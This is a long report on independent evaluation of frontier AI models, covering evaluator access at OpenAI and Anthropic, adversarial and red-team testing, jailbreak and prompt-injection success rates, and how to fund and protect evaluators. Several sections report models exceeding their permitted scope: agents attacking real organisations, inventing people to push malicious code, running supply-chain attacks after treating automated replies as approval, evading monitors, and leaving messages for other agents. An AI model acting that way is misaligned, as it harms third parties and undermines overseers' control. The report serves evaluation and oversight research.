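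Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training and improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make the models safer, but it counts as vetting only if Goodfire also judges a claim that someone else will rely on.

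### Why the companies want confidentiality

Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open as they went on. Another explained that such disputes are hard to avoid because the information a company regards as its most valuable intellectual property can also be what a reviewer needs to assess a risk.

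For example, a rival could copy a clever reward scheme used in training, and the same scheme might have taught the model to deceive its monitors. Companies also worry that evaluators could later take what they learned to a competitor.

These concerns justify keeping details out of a public report more than keeping them from the reviewer. Apollo could write that one type of training task rewarded the model for evading its monitors, without describing the task. Readers would have to trust Apollo's description, which is better than trusting OpenAI's alone. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

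The rules for staff interviews at OpenAI are more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can check the logs for a gap and report any it finds. If the logs aren't available, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

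The rule has some merit, because a casual remark can be wrong and the rule prevents Apollo from presenting rumours as findings. But it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its employees know, which are the facts an outsider most needs to ask them about.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers told reporters that the November agreements fell well short of this.

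Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, according to NPR's report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considered conversations with employees important because employees can tell outside assessors what the assessors have overlooked. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. This rule will probably make employees less willing to report problems quietly.

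Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He knows first-hand how OpenAI works with outsiders, but he is also in dispute with the company.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR described ideal access to code and infrastructure as comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

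OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Its announcement linked the assessments to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement discussed in the section on legal requirements. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but thought they clearly failed to meet the promise.

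The critics are right about the plain meaning of the words. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without permission and read their messages. METR's access at Anthropic is also incomplete, but it is much closer to an ordinary employee's. Apollo's assessment can still be useful, because checking four specific claims requires much less than full access. Whether Apollo has enough access depends on what each claim covers and which records Apollo can see.

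This became a public dispute in early December, which Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) recounts based on TechCrunch's reporting. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI wasn't providing the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the entire scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit on access lies.

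Both descriptions may be accurate, since even the largest reinforcement learning run is only part of a model's training. Apollo might be able to conclude from the run's records that it did not reward subversion, but not that training as a whole didn't, because another stage might have. The records also wouldn't show what models did when OpenAI's staff used them for everyday work.

The period a review covers could matter as much. According to ITPro, California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that he says showed a "loss of control". If any of these involved an attempt at subversion, the claim that models have never attempted it during internal use would be false. A review of a few quiet weeks in the autumn would miss the attempt, though everything in its report could still be accurate.

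Nightingale expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion, and Apollo's agreement lets it explain publicly what it couldn't assess. If Apollo's report is inconclusive, OpenAI shouldn't use the affected claims to justify further training or a release until someone has checked them. The agreement doesn't appear to require OpenAI to wait, and nobody had announced a date for Apollo's reports by early December.

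### First findings from inside OpenAI

Two earlier exercises at OpenAI suggest what reviewers can find with this kind of access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. They initially had two days on site, and two further visits brought the total to six. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

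Random sampling works poorly for rare events. A reviewer who reads 299 randomly chosen transcripts out of a million and finds no bad ones can rule out only rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence, so nearly 10,000 bad transcripts could remain. Reviewers therefore need software to search the records, and they have to test that software by planting known bad transcripts among them, just as they would test a developer's monitor.

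From 21 July to 11 August, the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the building. The two organisations published the results on 22 October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

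A flaw like that weakens the evidence that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because a monitor that agents can evade could miss their attempts. An evaluator who could only query the finished model would have been unlikely to find it. The discovery doesn't show that any agent had used the flaw, and OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system while the researchers examined it.

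OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not disclose the redactions independently. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

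## Adversarial testing of the model and of the argument

A monitoring system can work well in ordinary sessions and still have a gap that lets an agent hide hundreds of its actions, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. An average score would hardly reflect such a gap, because it measures how the system usually performs. An adversarial test is designed to find how badly the system can perform within a stated range of conditions. The range has to be stated because any system will fail if the tester may do anything.

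Average performance is probably a good enough measure for a tool that suggests email subject lines, but not when a single failure can do great harm or when someone who wants the system to fail can choose the input.

### Letting the other side choose the test cases

Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) formalised this idea for the criminal courts in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, which proposes a way for defence lawyers to test software that prosecutors use as evidence. Their main example is software that compares a defendant's DNA with a crime-scene sample, which often contains DNA from several people. The program estimates how much more likely the sample would be if the defendant had contributed to it than if a random person had. In a 2016 case, two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample.

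The makers of these programs often helped write the validation studies they cite. The chief executive of the company behind one program, TrueAllele, co-wrote seven of the eight studies in one list and was thanked for his advice in the eighth. Even an independent study measures accuracy only on the samples its designers chose. Abebe and colleagues imagine a program that is always right about 99% of DNA mixtures and always wrong about the other 1%. A defendant whose sample was in the 1% would get a wrong result despite the program's high overall accuracy.

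In their definition, *A* is the program and *Q* is a type of test case, or strictly a probability distribution over cases. The function check(*A*, *Q*) returns "pass" if the program does well enough on cases of that type, for example by keeping its error rate below 5%. *F* is a family of such types. The program passes robust adversarial testing if

check(*A*, *Q*) = Pass for every *Q* in *F*

The defence chooses both the family and the check. If the crime-scene sample contains DNA from two people, the family might consist of these types of two-person mixture:

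- mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram)
- mixtures that a laboratory analysed with equipment from the same manufacturer
- mixtures in which one person contributed two to four times as much DNA as the other

Suppose the program's error rates on these three types are 1%, 2% and 9%. The average of 4% would pass a 5% limit, but the program fails because of the last type. It also fails if any type has too few test cases to estimate its error rate with confidence, so missing data count against the program rather than the defendant.

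The defence could abuse this freedom by choosing only cases where the program is known to fail. The prosecution could then ask the judge to exclude the results as irrelevant. But a family that is too large or too specific would rule out all software of this kind. Abebe and colleagues don't settle who decides when the two sides disagree about what is reasonable.

The framework is still a proposal rather than an established court procedure. Angela Jin, who co-wrote it, has since studied what makes this kind of scrutiny difficult in practice. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with public defenders' offices. Several complained that prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence once a judge had allowed the defence to examine the program rigorously. This may help that defendant, but it leaves the program untested for the next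 case. Defenders also struggled to find experts, and to persuade judges and jurors who trusted the software. Wexler, another co-author of the framework, has since argued for understandable metrics instead of fixed pass marks (see the section on screening). The framework could accommodate this, since a tester can report the worst result in the family instead of a pass or a fail.

The same definition works for AI systems in general. For the Epic Sepsis Model, the family could have been a set of hospitals, with the model required to produce an acceptable result at each one. For a general-purpose model, it could be a set of harnesses, languages or budgets. Someone who would suffer from a failure, or who acts for those who would, should choose the family.

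### Planning a red-team exercise

A red-team result means little unless the attackers and the developer agree on the terms beforehand. The table uses the example of a fictional bank that wants to give its customers an AI assistant.

| What to agree | In the bank's case |
|---|---|
| The claim under attack | The assistant never gives one customer's account details to another |
| Permitted access | Ordinary customer accounts and the assistant's written instructions, but not the bank's servers |
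| Budget of time and skill | Four people with experience of investigating fraud, ten days each, and 20,000 queries |
| Success criterion | The assistant reveals any detail from the records of invented customers, and two reviewers confirm it |
| Stopping rule | The team stops when the budget runs out, or at once if it reaches a real customer's data |
| Retest after a fix | The team repeats its successful attacks with variations, and a second team starts afresh |

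Testers can be given more access than a criminal would have. Reading the assistant's instructions takes an hour and may replace weeks of guesswork, so a short exercise can simulate a long attack. The testing budget should reflect the attackers that the claim is about. Four fraud investigators could test a claim about ordinary criminals but not one about a foreign intelligence service.

A single successful attack disproves a claim that the model never does something, but the team should keep testing, because the developer might otherwise fix one fault and leave others. The retest matters because a fix may block only the exact attack in the team's report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two precautions against this. OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model. It also took half of the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacking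 model that it had not used to produce training data, which makes it harder for Astra to pass merely by recognising familiar attacks.

Testers who stop too early, for example because their budget runs out, may report serious vulnerabilities as harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the American government's testing body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because of the system's other protections. After more analysis, it combined them with a different kind of attack and could take control of the agent's computer session about half the time.

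### What "no failure found" supports

If a red team finds nothing, the bank can say that this team, with this access and budget, found no way to make the assistant fail. Whether that is reassuring depends on how long such a team would normally need to find a failure.

UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many harmful requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models.

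Suppose a team needs five hours on average, and its chance of success is the same in every hour. The probability that it finds nothing in *t* hours is then

e^(−*t*/5)

After one hour this is 82%, and after 15 hours it is 5%, so an hour without a jailbreak is almost no evidence. A developer that cites a failed search should therefore also say how long the same team took to break earlier models. This comparison can go out of date, since in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

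The budget matters just as much when the model is the attacker. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in, and expected that no model released in 2026 would breach it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success. If UK AISI had stopped each run after 40 hours, at least half of those successes would have been recorded as failures. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. If the attempts were independent, the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is about 78%.

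GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but Help Net Security reports UK AISI's warning that better software around the models, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. A developer who cited the failures as evidence of inability might therefore be wrong. The successes are limited evidence too, because the developers' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended. Adversarial tests need the same checks for faulty tasks as benchmarks do.

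### Why attack success rates mislead

Developers often summarise these exercises as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
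| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |

A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who can try 100 times. Real attackers may succeed more often because they learn from their failures, or less often because the developer can block their accounts. A good test of a product would measure how many attempts an attacker gets before being blocked and how easily the attacker can open a new account.

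OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions for an AI agent, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have needed about 18 attempts for an even chance of success before and would need about 330 now. This is a large improvement, but some attackers can easily make 330 attempts.

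OpenAI also had the security company Gray Swan test Astra on 1,810 attacks of this kind with safeguards on. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% figure alone isn't enough to work out the rate for 100 attempts. If every scenario were equally hard, the rate would rise to about 45%. If attacks always succeeded in a few scenarios and never in the rest, it would stay at 8.5%. OpenAI's chart also has results for one and ten attempts, which help distinguish the two possibilities.

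In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that published studies often compare success rates that measure different things. For example, Huang and colleagues reported that their method for getting past a model's safeguards succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a rival method. But their method generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method is better.

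Chu and colleagues compared 17 methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, but they gave baseline requests without any special method only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues gave these plain requests 50 tries on one of the safest models in the first study and got a success rate of 83%, compared with 88% for the best of the 17 methods. The two figures come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but repetition may explain most of that method's apparent advantage.

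The requests used in a test can also be flawed. Chu and colleagues' collection of 160 "harmful" requests includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the collection's ten requests about political activities to clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may get a bad score without having done anything wrong.

Somebody also has to decide which attacks succeeded, and this is often another AI model. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is

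reported rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes with each system. When successful attacks are rare, most of the reported successes can be false alarms. If 0.1% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks will report a success rate of about 1.1%. Missed successes are more dangerous than false alarms for an absence claim, because they can make a failed test look clean.

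None of this affects a red team that only wants to show that a failure is possible, because one confirmed example is enough for that.

### When the test itself causes harm

To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, give it good tools and set it a very hard task. In the summer of 2026, several models tested this way attacked real targets.

The attack on Hugging Face, described in the last section, began in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) attributes the access to a mistake that left a third party's test environment connected to the open internet. Anthropic temporarily suspended external cyber evaluations, which was prudent but reduced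 the outside evidence about what its models could do. CyberScoop reported that a private cybersecurity tester had also seen models act against real systems on the internet.

The most detailed public account is UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to argue for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. The activity had gone on for three days when UK AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented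 it.

UK AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several that they were not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. That doesn't entirely excuse the behaviour, since agents acted the same way in other runs with correct instructions.

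The incident also affected the evidence. One agent left public messages and accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used them. The runs were therefore not independent, and a success in one might have depended partly on another.

UK AISI has since begun to restrict internet access, watch evaluations as they happen and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Any red-team plan for a capable agent should include these precautions, plus a named person with the power to stop the test.

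### Astra's contradictory results

Testers can avoid harming anybody by simulating the internet too. UK AISI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) switched off. It published the results on 28 September. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. These attacks went beyond what the task allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

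Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. According to Help Net Security, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks.

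OpenAI had published an apparently opposite result. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test from extremely hard hacking problems and added a "honeypot", a tempting shortcut in a part of the test system that the model was not supposed to attack. Without production safeguards, Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of cases at its highest effort setting. Astra never did. This result suggests that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its limits, whereas UK AISI's test suggests that it was worse.

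Both results can be correct, because the tests cover different conditions. OpenAI's offered the model two particular shortcuts, while UK AISI's surrounded it with simulated developers and software projects. Abebe and colleagues' definition is meant for this situation, since a claim that Astra respects its limits would have to pass in both settings. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

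The 29.2% is not the chance that a customer's copy of Astra will attack someone, because the public version has the classifiers and OpenAI also monitors the model's use of tools. UK AISI also chose a scenario that invited this behaviour, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But UK AISI thinks it is possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

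Astra's own restraint wasn't enough in these simulations, so a claim that the public product is safe needs separate evidence that its classifiers and monitors work. OpenAI's own tests give reason for caution, because Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when instructed to.

### Attacking the argument

The same facts can support a weak or a strong argument, so it makes sense to attack the argument as well. UK AISI defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. It starts with a main claim, divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A critic can look for weaknesses in each part of this structure.

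Suppose a safety case claimed that Astra stays within its authorised limits and offered the honeypot test as evidence. A critic could dispute the conclusion by pointing to UK AISI's simulations. In a milder counterexample from OpenAI's own card, Astra tried to get around workplace restrictions in 19% of test runs (Sol did so in 64%). A critic could also doubt the evidence and ask whether the honeypot worked as intended, since OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on a health test in the same card because of a misconfiguration. Or a critic could accept the evidence but question the inference, because a model that recognised the test would have had a reason to leave the honeypot alone.

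The developer should have to answer each objection in writing with new evidence, a narrower claim or an admission that it has no answer. Here the sensible response is to narrow the claim to "Astra did not attack planted services during very hard hacking tasks". That claim is true but far too weak to justify a release, so the developer would have to rely on the safeguards instead.

Someone has to be appointed to raise objections. Employees may hesitate to criticise a product their colleagues want to launch, but an appointed critic needs no special reason to object. Abebe and colleagues make a similar argument about courts. They think neutral oversight bodies are valuable but poorly placed to carry out the hardest tests, and want technical experts to work inside public defenders' offices, whose lawyers already have a duty to contest the prosecution's evidence. An appointed critic can still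 make only token objections, or raise many trivial ones to look busy.

One check is to appoint two critics who work separately. Suppose one finds 12 serious objections and the other finds 10, and that 6 appear on both lists. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the critics have found 16 different objections, so perhaps four remain. This estimate assumes all objections are equally easy to find, but subtle ones are harder for both critics, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, if the two lists hardly overlap, the developer knows the search is far from complete.

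### Kantrowitz's science court

The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to create an institution for this kind of criticism. In 1967 he argued that government decisions often mixed scientific questions with political and moral ones, and that governments' scientific advisers had often already taken sides. He proposed separating the scientific questions from the rest, separating the advocates from the judges, and publishing the judges' conclusions.

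In 1976 a White House advisory task force under Kantrowitz planned an experiment in which advocates for each side would list the factual statements they considered important. The other side would accept or challenge each statement, and the two sides would then argue over the challenged ones, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would rule on the facts but would not recommend policy.

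The idea came closest to being tested in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to examine the health and safety effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were protesting against. The two sides couldn't agree on the terms, and the hearing never took place. Many of the farmers also doubted that the line was needed and didn't want it on their land, and a ruling on health effects would not have settled either complaint. Kantrowitz later tried smaller exercises on missile defence at Dartmouth College, but the science court never became a regular part of government.

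Critics doubted that anyone could neatly separate facts from values. The choice of question favours one side, and the amount of evidence needed depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. Others thought that advocates would try to win rather than find the truth, or that the public would treat a ruling on uncertain science as final. Participation was also voluntary.

Capability claims avoid some of these problems. Whether a model can break into a specified network within 40 hours is a much narrower question than whether a power line is safe, and people can test it. The threshold for release would still be a value judgement, which the panel would have to leave to others. Developers would be harder to recruit, because those with weak evidence would have good reason to stay away, as software companies did when they withdrew evidence from trials.

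The list of accepted and challenged statements could be useful even without a court. OpenAI and a critic could probably both accept that Astra left the honeypot alone and that it carried out attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulated runs. Their dispute would then be about which test better resembles the work customers will give the model, and more testing under realistic conditions could help settle it.

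## Who chooses, pays and protects the evaluators

Developers usually choose their own outside evaluators, often pay them and decide what they can see. They can also retaliate against evaluators afterwards, and an evaluator who finds too many problems may not be chosen again. This gives a developer some influence over the result, even if it never asks for a favourable report.

### How an evaluator becomes dependent

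A developer that chooses its evaluator has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and evaluators who want to be chosen know this. The choice can distort the evidence even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three teams would each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time, independently of one another. A developer that hired all three and published only the most favourable report would have a 49% chance of getting a clean report for a dangerous model. The best remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator. Failing that, the developer could announce each evaluation before it starts, so that outsiders would notice if a report never appeared.

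Payment creates a similar pressure, because an evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to soften its findings. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many evaluators are small and that some of their staff may still own shares in an AI company they used to work for. Others may hope to work for a company they are evaluating. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. A flat fee from a third party would remove much of the pressure, and evaluators could require their staff to sell such shares or stay out of the evaluation.

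A developer can also influence an evaluation by controlling what the evaluator can access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that outside evaluators typically can't examine a model's internals. An evaluator that hopes for better access next time may avoid annoying the developer. Both sides should agree in writing what access each claim requires, and the evaluator should be free to publish a list of refused requests. Such a list would have helped outsiders judge the dispute between Apollo and OpenAI over what Apollo could see.

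After an unwelcome report, the developer could sue for breach of confidentiality, close the evaluator's accounts or refuse to share its next model. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on these pressures comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably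 didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat into a treatment group of 233 and a control group of 240, which kept the old system. The two-year treatment had four parts:

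- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

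Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some control plants, which showed how badly the old system worked. Auditors reported that 93% of the control plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors put 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% were really in that range.

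Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group reported readings as within the limits 29 percentage points more often than the back-checks did. The treatment cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time also reported more violations at plants in the treatment group. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

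The treatment plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the effect, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

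The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

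The trial can't show which part of the treatment mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group received all of the parts. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings.

Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The audited company can therefore pay for the audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee. India's national rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Law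 and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Would this work for AI?

The 80% reduction is not a forecast for AI, because auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators do so. METR has published criticism of companies that give it access. The more likely problems in AI are narrow questions, short tests and findings that evaluators leave out.

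Random assignment is also harder when there are few evaluators. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, and all of them could measure the same pollutants. Apollo specialises in testing for scheming and SecureBio in biology, so a lottery between them would make little sense. A neutral body could instead choose from the few teams qualified to check a particular claim, and explain its choice.

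Back-checks would need the biggest changes. The engineering colleges could repeat a measurement by putting the same kind of instrument in the same chimney. AI evaluators have no such instrument. METR, for example, got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. A second team could still regrade a random sample of transcripts or rerun some tasks. A more demanding check would give evaluators a model that secretly has the ability in question and see whether they find it.

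Back-checks also deter less when an evaluator produces few reports. With a 20% chance of a back-check on each reading, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11% chance of escaping every check. An evaluator that produces three reports a year, all misleading, would escape 51% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, someone would have to check more than half of the reports. This would be expensive, but it may be affordable because there are few important releases.

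Duflo and colleagues expect other industries to need different arrangements. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor takes a long time to learn how a client works. They also think evaluators may care more about their reputations in a market with few firms, though they note that concern for reputation hasn't kept American financial audits reliable without oversight.

### What evaluators are asking for

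In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had endorsed embedded evaluators, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- **Independence.** Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
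- **Several points of view.** Companies bring in multiple organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their findings, methods and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect certain interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
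- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies can't punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after a critical report.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

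The access condition requires more than the later agreements provide. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR, and OpenAI limits which employees Apollo can talk to.

The five conditions do less about who selects and pays evaluators. A developer could meet them all and still choose and pay its evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator with a flat fee can still worry about getting the next contract, so the funding requirement matters a great deal, but the signatories don't specify who should provide the money. Some signatories also work for evaluators such as METR and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for their services. Their arguments may still be right, but a public body should set the final standard. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be (European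 Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

### Four ways to pay for evaluations

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, contributing, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them from it. Evaluators working with a single company would rotate after a set period.

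Koivula and Tlaie take the German inspection association TÜV as their model. It began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector that also insures the boiler loses money if it overlooks a fault, so it has a strong reason to be careful. Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to offer AI companies lower premiums for credible outside evaluations, but acknowledge that AI risks may be too large and widespread for this to work easily.

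| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | Funding grows with the number of models | The evaluator needs the developer's next contract | A fixed fee and an outside body that chooses the evaluator |
| A pooled levy | No single developer pays its own evaluator | All contributors may prefer lenient evaluators | Compulsory contributions and a board that the companies don't control |
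| Public money | The evaluator has no commercial tie to the developer | A new government can change priorities or cut staff | Funding set by law for several years |
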